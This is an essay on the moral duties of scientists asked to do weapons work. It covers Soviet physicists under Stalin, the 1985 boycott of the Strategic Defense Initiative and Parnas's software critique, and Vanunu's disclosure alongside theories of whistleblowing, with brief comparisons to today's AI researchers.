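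Sakharov worked willingly once he was assigned. Within months he had found the bomb design that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. He believed that parity with the United States would prevent another war. He recalled feeling the "exceptional and crucial importance" of his work, according to the American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker*. Prisoners had built the secret town where he lived, and every morning guards with dogs marched lines of them past his window. He later wrote that he had needed an illusory world to justify himself.

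A test in November 1955 killed a soldier and a small girl. Sakharov "could not escape a feeling of complicity", though he did not hold himself personally responsible. At the banquet that evening he proposed a toast, hoping that their devices would always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director, answered with an obscene joke whose point was that scientists made the bombs and other people would aim them.

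In 1958 Sakharov published two articles on the deaths that fallout from nuclear tests would cause. Khrushchev personally approved the one for general readers, because the Soviet Union had just suspended its own tests and wanted to embarrass the United States. In July 1961 Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note opposing new tests, and Khrushchev berated him over dinner for at least half an hour. Sakharov then went back and led the work on the largest bomb ever exploded.

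Sakharov broke openly with the government in 1968, when he let an essay on nuclear war and intellectual freedom circulate underground and reach the Western press. Officials barred him from secret work. In January 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, they exiled him without trial to the closed city of Gorky, where he stayed for almost seven years. Holloway points out that anyone who had tried this in the 1930s would have disappeared at once.

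### Duress excuses but does not justify

To justify an act is to show that it was right in the circumstances, while to excuse it is to accept that it was wrong but argue that the person deserves less blame, or none. Duress, a serious threat that pushes someone into an act, is usually an excuse. If building a bomb for Stalin was wrong, Beria's threats did not make it right, but they may mean nobody should blame Landau for it.

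Acting under threat is an excuse only while the threat lasts, and Landau behaved as though he understood that. Sakharov justified his work by arguing that parity would keep the peace. That argument did not depend on a threat, so Stalin's death gave him no reason to stop, and he had to discover its weaknesses for himself. Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, carried out the government's orders against geneticists but quietly softened other orders, and in 1947 he privately asked another institute to hire Kapitsa. He could have argued that a replacement would have done more damage. Kozhevnikov thinks that might be true, but a person can say the same about carrying out almost any order.

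How far fear excuses a person depends on how reasonable it is, and Landau's was more reasonable than most. Holloway repeats a story, possibly invented, that Beria chose the prizes after the first Soviet test by looking up the punishments for failure. Those he would have shot became Heroes of Socialist Labour, and those who would have received the longest prison terms got the next award down. Kapitsa survived leaving the project because Stalin overruled Beria, but Landau could not have counted on the same protection.

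Even a threat of death does not excuse everything. In 1997 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled on the case of Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who had shot unarmed prisoners near Srebrenica after being told to do it or be shot with them. The judges decided by three votes to two that duress could reduce his sentence but not acquit him. Landau's calculations were much further removed from any killing, and a weapon built to deter might never kill anyone.

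### How much a duty can cost

In "Saints and Heroes" (1958) the philosopher J. O. Urmson argued that sorting acts into required, permitted and forbidden leaves no room for the best ones. Nobody could demand that a doctor volunteer to work in a plague-ridden city, even if the doctor says he only did his duty. Urmson thought that basic duties must be ones ordinary people can keep, or people will stop taking duty seriously. By that standard, Sakharov's open dissent was heroic, and his colleagues violated no duty by keeping quiet. But ordinary people adjust to their surroundings, so where nearly everyone works for the secret police chief, the standard can end up requiring nothing.

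Peter Singer set a much higher standard in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), arguing that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. A physicist who could prevent a nuclear war by going to prison would have to go. But the principle requires a sacrifice only if it would prevent something bad. If colleagues would have finished Landau's calculations anyway, his refusal would have prevented nothing, so the principle would not have required it. Sakharov's ideas were harder to replace, so the principle required more of him.

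Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that nobody has to give up more to help others than she would if everyone did their part. Suppose that 50 physicists can refuse to work on a project. If all of them refuse, the government cannot imprison its whole laboratory, and each loses a bonus, which we can count as a loss of 1 unit. If one refuses alone, she goes to prison, a loss of 100 units. Murphy would not require her to lose more than 1 unit, so she may keep working. Singer's principle would still require her to refuse if that prevented something worse than her imprisonment.

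Murphy's limit seems to let all 50 carry on while each waits for the others. They still owe the less demanding step of finding out whether the others would act. Under Stalin even that step was dangerous, though it sometimes worked. In 1952, when a campaign against Einstein's theories threatened Soviet physics, eleven physicists, including Landau and Sakharov, wrote to Beria that nuclear technology depended on those theories. No purge followed. According to The Independent, Landau called the survival of Soviet physics the first successful case of nuclear deterrence.

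### Harming and failing to prevent harm

Singer and Murphy were writing about duties to help. Most people accept that we must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm. For example, a woman who need not die to save a stranger still may not kill one to save herself. Murphy's idea of a fair share would not excuse her, because she may not kill even if other people do.

Much therefore depends on whether weapons work counts as doing harm. A calculation for a bomb contributes to harm only if other people use the bomb. The case for expecting scientists to accept serious hardship rather than take part is stronger when the weapon is more likely to be used and their contribution is harder to replace. Work on atmospheric tests more clearly counts as doing harm, because the fallout harms people even if there is no war.

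Sakharov estimated that each megaton of testing would kill up to 10,000 people over 5,000 years. For a "clean" hydrogen bomb, with almost no fission products, his figure was 6,600 over 8,000 years. The bomb he prepared in 1961 had a yield of about 50 megatons, so by his own figures it would eventually kill between 330,000 and 500,000 people. He assumed that even the smallest dose of radiation can do harm, which scientists still debate. Teller was less worried, and estimated in *Our Nuclear Future* (1958) that tests added only about a hundredth of the dose people already received from other sources. But Sakharov believed his own figures, and his duty depended on what he had good reason to believe.

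By 1961 Sakharov was risking his career, not his life, so on these figures he should have refused. In his defence, sakharov.space credits him with cutting the bomb's power from 100 megatons to 50, which another designer might not have done. He also kept enough standing to press for the ban on atmospheric tests signed in 1963. This is the same kind of justification as Vavilov's, but with better evidence.

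### Four duties and three men

A scientist under such a government might have a duty not to volunteer, not to do more than her superiors require, to refuse the work, or to resist openly. Each usually requires a greater sacrifice than the one before. The first three are duties not to contribute to harm. Open resistance is mostly an attempt to prevent harm by others, so she can't be obliged to sacrifice as much for it, even though it is usually the most dangerous of the four.

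| Duty | Kapitsa | Landau | Sakharov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to volunteer | Met in 1945, when Stalin's government brought him in; later he offered Stalin research with military uses | Met, as far as the evidence goes | Met in 1946 and 1947, for other reasons |
| Not to do more than required | Not met; he pressed for a quicker, cheaper bomb | Met by 1952, by his own account | Not met; he proposed new designs |
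| To refuse | Left in 1945, for disputed reasons | Met after Stalin's death | Not met; officials removed him |
| To resist openly | Not met; he complained in private letters | Not met | Met from 1968 |

Sakharov met the most dangerous duty but never met the second. He even proposed a giant nuclear torpedo to destroy ports, and dropped the idea only when an admiral told him that such mass killing was repugnant. Landau never protested in public, but he did better on the second duty. Fear excuses failing that duty less than failing the others, because nobody threatened physicists for not proposing weapons like the torpedo.

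### Who can afford to refuse now

The Chinese government has reportedly begun to restrict foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026, citing unnamed people, that the limits covered founders, researchers and executives at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* says that people on strategically important projects need official permission to leave the country. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that employers are asking top researchers to hand in their passports. Foreign investment rules that took effect on 1 July also restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad. The apparent aim is to protect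 trade secrets, according to Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026).

These limits are far milder than what Landau faced. A researcher who loses her passport can still resign and join a Chinese firm that makes medical software, but she can't take a job abroad or explain her reasons from somewhere safe. Travel limits can also slowly make a scientist more dependent on the government. Once Kapitsa could not return to Cambridge, he relied on the Soviet government for every piece of equipment, and it had less need to threaten him because it controlled his only laboratory.

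Immigrants in the United States face a different pressure. A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor, change her status or leave. If she refuses an assignment and the company dismisses her, her children may have to move to another country. An AI researcher can often find a new employer before she resigns, so leaving quietly may do her little harm. Refusing openly is much riskier, because the company then decides when her job ends.

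A well-paid citizen can usually find other work. She may have to give up shares in the company, but losing a lot of money is not always a large sacrifice. Someone whose income falls from $1 million to $250,000 can still pay her rent, even though she loses more dollars than a technician who loses a $90,000 job.

Everyone has the same duty not to do wrongful work, but people who are free to refuse can't use coercion as an excuse for breaking it. Freedom alone doesn't give anyone a reason to refuse justified work. If it did, researchers in open countries would have to withdraw while coerced researchers elsewhere carried on, and the less free state would gain the lead. A rival that can compel its scientists to stay is more likely to succeed, which may strengthen a conditional justification for competing with it. An American researcher still has to show that this justification holds, and if it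 doesn't, she can't claim the excuse of coercion that her Chinese colleague has.

The difficulty of refusing should count for less when people created it themselves. An engineer who takes on a mortgage that only her present salary can cover has made refusing harder, and if she saw the problem coming, she can't treat the mortgage as something imposed on her. A visa rule or a confiscated passport is different, because she did not choose it.

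Freedom does add to what a person owes when the duty is to speak up or to help others. A citizen can raise an objection in a meeting at perhaps a tenth of the risk faced by a colleague on a visa who shares it but is afraid to voice it. On Murphy's view, if both owe the same sacrifice, the citizen has to do more with hers. Influence also matters. Kapitsa was hardly free in 1938, but he was one of the few people whose letters Stalin might read, and he used that position to help get Landau out of prison.

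## The boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1985

In the 1980s, thousands of American scientists pledged to take no money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a defence against nuclear missiles. They could refuse military work at far less risk than Landau or Sakharov. Many of them thought SDI could never do what the president had promised, whereas Rotblat had left a bomb project that he expected to succeed.

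In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked the scientists who had created nuclear weapons to find a way to make them "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon set up an office to study sensors and weapons, many of them in space, that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight, and critics soon called the programme "Star Wars". Its software would have to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether it had hit, all within minutes and with almost no chance for a person to step in.

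### Parnas's technical argument

David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, had consulted for the US Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and helped develop software for a Navy fighter-bomber. In May 1985 the SDI office invited him to join a ten-member panel on the system's computing, at $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his letter. He was the first scientist known to have quit the programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*.

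Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began by explaining why software is less reliable than most engineering products. In a bridge or an amplifier, a small change to the input normally causes a small change in the output, so an engineer can test a few cases and infer the rest. A program can behave quite differently when one condition changes, and nobody can test every case. If a program's behaviour depends on 100 yes-or-no conditions, testing all of the roughly 10³⁰ combinations at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Programmers rely on trial and error, releasing software with faults and correcting them as users find them.

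Missile defence would rule out that method. Programmers have to make assumptions about the enemy's missiles to decide, for example, how often a sensor takes a reading and how to filter out noise. Soviet engineers could change the missiles and decoys and keep the change hidden until the attack. The attack might also destroy part of the computer network, and nobody could predict which part. Parnas had seen software cope with broken components only where designers could predict the likely failures, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and its deadlines could slip. He thought none of these conditions would hold in a nuclear war.

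No one could test the system realistically either. A simulated attack contains its designers' guesses about the enemy, so software built on a wrong guess can pass the simulation and fail in a war. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software requires ground tests and then flights that imitate battle, and faults still turn up in combat, where programmers repair them on the spot. Parnas described debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A nuclear attack would probably be over before anyone had found the fault.

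Some people hoped that artificial intelligence would solve these problems. The leading method at the time was to ask experts for their rules of thumb and write them into a program. Parnas objected that such rules are inconsistent and incomplete, and that programmers who keep adding rules to cover new cases end up with software whose behavior nobody can predict. His second objection was that some of the tasks had no experts to ask, since he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Present-day AI systems learn from data, not experts' rules, so the first objection does not directly apply to them, though some of their developers have called them too unreliable for autonomous weapons. The second still applies, because nobody has data on an attack that an enemy has designed to be unlike any before it.

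Parnas also doubted that mathematical proof could make the software trustworthy. A proof can sometimes show that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, but the larger problem was that nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a defence against unknown missiles. A program could be proved to meet its specification and still fire at decoys. He concluded that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the system. He wrote that he could not build it himself even with unlimited resources, and he didn't expect another 20 years of research to change that.

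### The engineers who disagreed

Charles Seitz, a computer scientist at Caltech who stayed on the panel, told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced the system was either feasible or infeasible. Others thought Parnas had given up too soon, since the panel's job was to find problems and try to solve them.

Later that year Seitz and the panel's chairman, Danny Cohen, debated Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Seitz argued that if designers arranged the system as a hierarchy of separate units, engineers could build and test each unit by itself. Cohen cited the space shuttle as proof that large, complex software could work. Parnas answered that NASA could delay a launch until the last second, but a president could not ask Moscow to postpone a war.

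Bowyer (2002), in *“Star Wars” Revisited*, built a university course around the debate and judged that Seitz had not refuted Parnas, because Seitz explained how to build the system but not how to test it. Separate units would have stopped a fault in one from spreading to the rest, but they would all have failed together if they had relied on the same wrong assumption about Soviet decoys.

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, made a different objection in his *Statement on SDI*. He accused the critics of "wishful thinking", saying they were too ready to find scientific support for positions they held on other grounds. He denied that any principle of computer science showed the programs to be impossible. This is a fair reply to anyone who claimed such a principle, but Parnas's main claim was weaker and harder to answer. He argued that even if a working program existed,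 nobody could know beforehand that it worked.

Whether that matters depends on what the defence is for. Suppose that the Soviet Union launches 10,000 warheads. One defence always stops 90% of them, so 1,000 get through. Another has a 90% chance of stopping them all and a 10% chance of stopping none, so on average 1,000 get through that one too. Neither would protect cities as Reagan had promised, but either might deter an attack, because a Soviet general could not count on destroying American missiles on the ground. Parnas's argument therefore defeats the promise to the public but not this more modest case for missile defence, which did not require complete trust in the software.

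### Taking money for work that cannot succeed

Several scientists told Parnas that they knew the shield was impossible but wanted the programme to continue because it would pay for good research. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), an interview with *Peace Magazine*, he recalled that a typical answer was "But it is good for my laboratory." In the last of his eight essays, he asked whether this was honest when Americans were paying because of the hope they had been offered. He wrote that he was no expert on moral questions and left this one unanswered. But he argued that the programme was a poor way to pay for research, since the officials who chose the projects were often unable to judge them and every member of his own panel stood to profit if the programme continued.

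He was more definite in The New York Times (1985), where he called it "our duty, as scientists and engineers" to tell the president and the public that they had "no technological magic" of the kind Reagan wanted. He later subtitled his essay *SDI* (1988) "A Violation of Professional Responsibility". Stanford University's teaching page *Obligations* lists the rules he drew from the case: a professional is responsible for her own actions, cannot ignore ethics, and must make sure that she is solving a real problem and not merely pleasing her superiors.

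His position amounts to this argument:

1. The public pays for a project because it believes the project can achieve a stated aim.
2. An expert has good reason to think that it cannot.
3. By taking the money and saying nothing, she profits from the false belief and helps to keep it alive.
4. She should therefore correct the belief, or at least not profit from it.

Poor odds alone do not make a project wrong. A government that knows a line of research has a 5% chance of success can reasonably pay for it, and a scientist can honestly take the money. Her duty arises when the people paying have been led to believe the odds are better than she thinks they are.

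Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts but did not, and he kept his professorship. He was not a pacifist. He refused to work on nuclear weapons for any country, but he would have considered working on precise weapons that spared civilians.

Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons work at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, was in a harder position. Edward Teller was promoting an X-ray laser there that would be powered by a nuclear explosion. William Broad's *Teller's War* (1992) recounts how Woodruff tried to correct Teller's optimistic letters to senior officials and how the laboratory's director stopped him from sending his own. Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985, but the public did not learn of the quarrel for two years because the work was secret. Parnas could publish his essays because they relied on general knowledge of software.

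### The university pledge

In the spring of 1985 the SDI office invited academics to apply for research money. It received about 3,000 enquiries and described the universities' response as overwhelming. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois answered with petitions, which they later merged. Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright organised the Cornell petition, and John Kogut helped organise the one at Illinois.

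The signatories called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous", according to the American Physical Society's copy of the text. They argued that participants would lend their university's name to a programme "of dubious scientific validity" just when officials wanted prestigious names to win over Congress. They promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

By October more than 40 campuses had joined, and most physics professors at 12 of them had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* put the share at Princeton at 75%. A year after the drive began, the organisers counted 6,500 signatures, including 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut gave final figures of nearly 7,000 signatures and nearly 60% of the faculty in those departments.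 More than 3,800 of the signatories were senior academics, and most of the rest were graduate students and junior researchers.

These numbers measure opinion better than they measure the labour SDI lost. A cosmologist who would never have applied for SDI money gave up nothing by signing, while a specialist in lasers or computing might have given up years of funding.

Jack Ruina, who had argued against missile defences at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, was deeply worried by SDI but opposed the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he urged extreme caution about restricting university research and putting pressure on colleagues. A pledge to refuse SDI money binds only the person who signs it, but a student whose supervisor has signed may not feel free to disagree. Another scientist, quoted in *Physics Today*, said it would be dishonest for scientists to use their credentials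 to judge a programme they had not studied.

### What the boycott changed

The pledge had little effect on the research. The Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that people on both sides thought it unlikely to cripple the programme. Most of the money went to defence companies and government laboratories, and other researchers could take the university grants that signatories refused. Critics hoped instead to influence Congress. Congress gave SDI less than Reagan requested, at least partly because of concern about the federal deficit, but the programme's budget still rose to more than $3 billion for 1987.

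The boycott did more damage to the programme's public credibility, because officials could no longer plausibly claim that scientists were united behind it. Other protests also weakened that claim. In June 1986 scientists from government and industrial laboratories, some of them employed by defence contractors, sent *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* to correct the "erroneous impression" of nearly unanimous support. Shulman reported in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that 57% of the American Mathematical Society members who voted were in favour of lending SDI no support.

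A petition attracts people who already agree with it, so a survey is better evidence of what physicists thought. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, hired a polling firm to telephone 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory. They opposed the programme by nearly two to one, according to Physics Today (1986). 67% thought it very unlikely that the whole population could be protected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

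The pledge was separate from a study that the American Physical Society published in 1987, though people sometimes confuse the two. A panel with access to classified information examined lasers and particle beams for the study, and concluded that it would take a decade or more of research just to decide whether such weapons could work. The panel did not assess the software or ask anyone to refuse money. It included scientists from the weapons laboratories, so its findings carried weight with people who distrusted petitions.

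### Wiener and the Göttingen Eighteen

In January 1947, *The Atlantic Monthly* printed "A Scientist Rebels", a letter in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to give an aircraft company engineer a copy of a wartime paper that was useful for guided missiles. Wiener thought such missiles would serve mainly to kill civilians, and he said he would publish nothing more that militarists could use. He admitted that the engineer could get the paper elsewhere, so the refusal was largely a formality, but it let him raise the question in public. Unlike Parnas, Wiener objected to work that he expected to succeed.

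In 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wanted nuclear weapons for the West German army and called the smaller, tactical ones little more than a development of artillery. On 12 April eighteen leading nuclear scientists, among them Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max Born, replied in the newspapers that a single tactical weapon could do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. They also declared that none of them would take part in making, testing or using atomic weapons. West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to produce any, so the scientists were refusing work that nobody was yet asking them to do. Their correction of Adenauer mattered more than their refusal, because he had misled voters on a point that physicists could settle. Parliament still voted the next year to equip the army for nuclear weapons, though the warheads stayed under American control.

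### Civil clauses

A civil clause commits a whole university or laboratory to peaceful research. Under a strict clause, a physicist does not have to decide alone whether to accept a missile-defence grant, and she loses nothing to a less scrupulous colleague at the same institution. But Ruina's objection applies more strongly to a civil clause than to the pledge, because the clause also binds people who disagree with it. Germany's constitution protects freedom of research, and lawyers dispute how far a university can enforce such a clause against its professors.

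*Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) traces Germany's civil clauses to the founding of the Technical University of Berlin in 1946. Many universities have since adopted one, usually as a voluntary declaration. Japan's national science council renounced military research in 1950 and reaffirmed this position in 1967 and 2017.

Governments have turned against such commitments since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March 2024 the German research ministry called for closer cooperation between civilian and military research, and for funding to encourage it. That summer Bavaria banned civil clauses at its universities by law. In June the directors of DESY, a particle-physics laboratory in Hamburg, opened a discussion on whether to keep restricting its work to peaceful purposes, and opponents launched a petition. Altmann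 and colleagues, who want to keep the clauses, fear that institutions short of civilian money will drop them to qualify for defence funds.

### Refusing and speaking

If the signatories had wanted only to avoid SDI money, they could have done so quietly, as the American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out. Experts who know that a project will fail are more likely to have a duty to say so than a duty to refuse to work on it. Voters cannot check an argument about software themselves, and a tenured professor can explain it to them at little personal risk. The duty to speak is strongest for people whose field bears on the question. A physicist who knows nothing about software can still sign as a citizen, but she should not present her opinion as an expert finding.

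David Mermin, a physicist at Cornell, thought that experts who spoke out against the Strategic Defense Initiative should still not keep its grants. He told Physics Today that "no set of disclaimers" could cancel the endorsement that every application would convey to Congress. He was right, because the programme's officials cited the number of applicants as evidence of support, and legislators would see that number without the disclaimers. When a programme uses participation this way, an expert has to refuse the money as well as speak out. She can stay if nobody uses her participation to persuade the public and she has told her funders what she really expects.

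Reagan asked for SDI's funding on the grounds that it would protect Americans. Some of his defenders argue that even if the shield could never have worked, SDI helped bring down the Soviet Union, which strained itself to respond. On this view, an expert who spoke out was undermining a useful bluff. But such a bluff deceives the voters who pay for it as well as the enemy, and a scientist who joins for another reason has not agreed to take part in the deception.

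A purely technical refusal also gives no reason to stay away once the technology works. Kogut's "overriding reason" for the boycott was that SDI would make nuclear war more likely, and better software might not have changed that. A researcher with such an objection should state it alongside the technical one, because otherwise officials can reasonably treat her refusal as a request for more research.

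## Mordechai Vanunu and disclosure of secret projects

Opponents of the Strategic Defense Initiative could argue in public because their case rested on publicly available knowledge. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, could tell Israeli voters what their government had hidden from them only by breaking the law. In 1986 he described Israel's bomb production to a British newspaper and gave it photographs. Unlike Theodore Hall, who had given secrets to a rival state, Vanunu disclosed his to the public, and he spent 18 years in prison for it.

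### The disclosure

Vanunu joined the Dimona centre in 1976 and signed a promise to keep its secrets. The 1982 Lebanon war turned him against government policy. In his last two years at the centre he entered departments where he had no right to be, mostly on night shifts, and photographed documents, according to the Supreme Court of Israel's *HCJ 5211/04* (2004). He also photographed the plutonium separation section, as the reporter Peter Hounam recalled in Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*. He resigned in late 1985 and travelled to Australia, where a freelance journalist put him in touch with Hounam's paper, the *Sunday Times*.

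The newspaper brought him to London in September 1986 and asked two nuclear weapons experts, Theodore Taylor and Frank Barnaby, to check his account. It also put the story to the Israeli embassy, which dismissed him as a minor technician. Before the story appeared, an Israeli agent posing as an American tourist persuaded him to fly to Rome with her. Other agents drugged him there and took him to Israel by ship. The *Sunday Times* published on 5 October. In March 1988, after a closed trial, a Jerusalem court convicted him of aiding an enemy in war and of collecting and passing on secrets to harm the state.

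Vanunu spent more than 11 of his 18 years in prison in solitary confinement. Some accounts give 12 or 14 years, but the prison moved him in with other inmates in March 1998. Israel released him in April 2004 and, as of 2026, still forbids him to leave the country.

Vanunu said that Dimona produced about 30 kilograms of plutonium a year and that each weapon used about 4. At that rate, 20 years of production would supply about 150 weapons. Analysts concluded that Israel had between 100 and 200, according to the Arms Control Association's *Vanunu Released From Prison* (2004). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has since put the number at about 90. Vanunu also described the production of materials for boosted weapons, which are fission bombs made more powerful by a little fusion fuel.

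The campaigner Briemberg (1997) pointed out in *Vanunu* that other governments already knew Israel had the bomb, but that this had been kept from ordinary Israelis. The overall picture Vanunu disclosed was therefore more useful to voters than to Israel's enemies. But it led to little debate. Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and its parliament, the Knesset, did not openly debate them until February 2000.

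### Rotblat's defence

In October 1996 Joseph Rotblat chaired a conference in Tel Aviv that called for Vanunu's release. He told the audience that Vanunu was "not a traitor but a whistle-blower" and that the sentence was disproportionate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israeli Who Told Nuclear Secrets Is Championed*. Rotblat said that when he met Israel's president, Ezer Weizman, afterwards, Weizman told him that ten years in solitary was "not enough".

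Rotblat wanted states to make this kind of disclosure legal. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he observed that inspectors who catch 90 to 95% of cheating are good enough for most arms treaties but not for a ban on nuclear weapons, because a state that hid even a few bombs could blackmail the rest. He proposed that the treaty require every member state to give its citizens the right and the duty, under national law, to report breaches to an international authority, so that reporting would no longer be treason.

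The idea dated from the 1950s. In 1961 Leo Szilard suggested a reward of $1 million, which the accused government would pay and get back if the report proved false. Rotblat doubted that rewards were wise, because they might encourage false reports. To deter hoaxes, he suggested ignoring anonymous reports and punishing deliberate lies. He also wanted scientists' organisations to keep a register of colleagues with relevant skills and to notice when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing.

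Rotblat cited a 1958 poll in six countries as evidence that people would take part. In the poll, 84% of scientists and engineers said they were willing to report secret bomb-making, compared with 69% of other people. All six countries were democracies, and telling a pollster carries no risk. Rotblat accepted that reporting would be much harder under a dictator like Saddam Hussein, but he thought a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

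Vanunu does not fit the scheme as well as his supporters suggested. Israel had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its weapons broke no treaty promise, and there was no authority to receive his report. Rotblat also listed him with Sakharov and the Rosenbergs as people whom states had punished for following their conscience. Rotblat's own proposal would not have protected the Rosenbergs, who had secretly helped to arm a rival state.

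### Israel's case against him

The Christian Science Monitor's *Mordechai Vanunu's Crime* explained why many Israelis thought Vanunu's broken promise of secrecy was worse than treason. The Holocaust had convinced them that they might need nuclear weapons to survive, but it also made them uncomfortable with the thought of using them on another people. The government's ambiguity about whether it had such weapons had let them avoid the subject. This explains their anger, but sparing people that discomfort is a poor reason to keep an electorate uninformed.

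Israel's strategic argument is better. If it had admitted to having a bomb, Arab governments would have faced more pressure to build their own, and the United States would have found it harder to ignore the program. Vanunu's defenders reply that the silence mainly protected American aid, which US law restricts for countries that spread nuclear weapons.

The state also argued that Vanunu had more to reveal. Before his release, guards found notebooks in his cell in which he had drawn the plant's installations and processes from memory and translated his notes into English. In letters he had promised to publish everything he knew, and in one he offered to work for foreign intelligence agencies. The judges accepted that he still held harmful secrets and upheld the restrictions. They heard the experts on that point without Vanunu or his lawyers in the room, though the lawyers had agreed to this.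 Barnaby, who had questioned Vanunu in 1986, said that Vanunu had already told the newspaper everything.

The letters explain why officials distrusted Vanunu in 2004. They are weaker evidence of what he wanted in 1986, because he wrote them after many years in prison, most of which he spent alone. In his earlier *Acceptance speech* for the Right Livelihood Award, which his brother read for him, he called the passive acceptance of nuclear weapons "the disease of society today".

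### When disclosure is permitted or required

The business ethicist Richard De George wrote the best-known conditions for whistleblowing, with engineers in private companies in mind. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* lists them:

1. The organisation's product or policy will do serious harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to her superior and concluded that he will do nothing effective.
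3. She has tried the other internal procedures, as far as the danger makes reasonable.
4. She has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to think that disclosure will prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

De George holds that disclosure is permissible when his first three conditions are met and a duty when all five are. Vanunu's photographs were excellent evidence. He is not known to have raised his objection with a superior, but his superiors knew what the plant made, so he had little to report to them. He and his government disagreed about whether the weapons would harm the public or protect it. He had almost no reason to expect that a newspaper story would make Israel disarm, so De George's conditions did not require him to speak.

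The philosopher Michael Davis thinks this approach fails in general, because whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm and usually suffer for trying. A duty based on preventing harm would therefore hardly ever apply. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, he finds so many exceptions to the standard theory that they "seem to swamp the rule". In a passage quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, he derives the duty from "complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". On his account, an employee must disclose what she knows if her work will otherwise contribute to a serious wrong by her organisation.

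This suits someone who is still in the job. Vanunu had left Dimona almost a year before he spoke to the *Sunday Times*, and resigning had ended his contribution, as it had ended Rotblat's. He could answer that plutonium he had helped produce was still in warheads, but telling a newspaper did not remove it. An AI researcher whose model stays in use after she resigns could give a stronger version of that answer. If she knows of a hidden fault in the model, her past work goes on doing harm that disclosure could stop.

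Neither theory considers the special position of a state. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls the leaking of classified information "political vigilantism", because the leaker crosses a boundary that a democracy has set around its secrets. Delmas distinguishes leakers from traitors by their aim, which is to challenge how the state uses its power and not to weaken its defences. She thinks leaking is presumptively wrong in a basically democratic state, but that it can be justified under these conditions:

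- The state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate.
- The leaker has tried lawful routes first, unless they would be useless.
- She takes serious care to limit the harm, by choosing who receives the material and editing it.

A secret nuclear arsenal is about as clear an example as one could find of a policy that voters ought to debate. Vanunu's case is weaker on whether he used lawful routes. Crooked Timber (2004) quotes the blogger Jonathan Edelstein's complaint that Vanunu never approached left-wing members of the Knesset, and replies that British officials have also leaked defence secrets to the press without anyone calling them traitors. That reply addresses the charge of treason but not Vanunu's failure to approach a sympathetic legislator, who could have asked questions without publishing any photographs. But the Knesset took another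 14 years to hold an open debate, so such an approach would probably have failed.

Vanunu took some care to limit harm, but not enough. He chose a newspaper that checked his story for weeks, yet he gave it details of technical processes as well as the size of the arsenal. Voters needed to know roughly how many bombs their country had, but not how the plant separated lithium, which could help another country make its own bombs. The case for disclosing the arsenal's size is therefore much stronger than the case for disclosing the rest.

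### Who should judge a secret

The political theorist Rahul Sagar is more sceptical of leakers in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). He argues that an official who sees only one part of a programme can't weigh what secrecy achieves elsewhere, and that nobody elected her to decide. Sagar would still excuse a leak that exposes a clear abuse of authority, on strong evidence, with no more detail than necessary and under the leaker's own name. Vanunu gave his name and his evidence, but he exposed a policy that successive elected governments had chosen. A technician at the plant couldn't tell whether ambiguity was keeping Egypt or Syria from seeking a bomb. Delmas would count the policy as a fit subject for disclosure without the proof of abuse that Sagar would want.

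Cleared legislators and judges could instead review secrets on the public's behalf. Bellaby (2018), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, objects that this only adds "another layer of unobserved actors". At the Israeli hearing of 2004, for example, the judges relied on experts whom the other side could not question. Even so, the judges did not work for the nuclear centre, and having such outside reviewers is better than having no reviewers.

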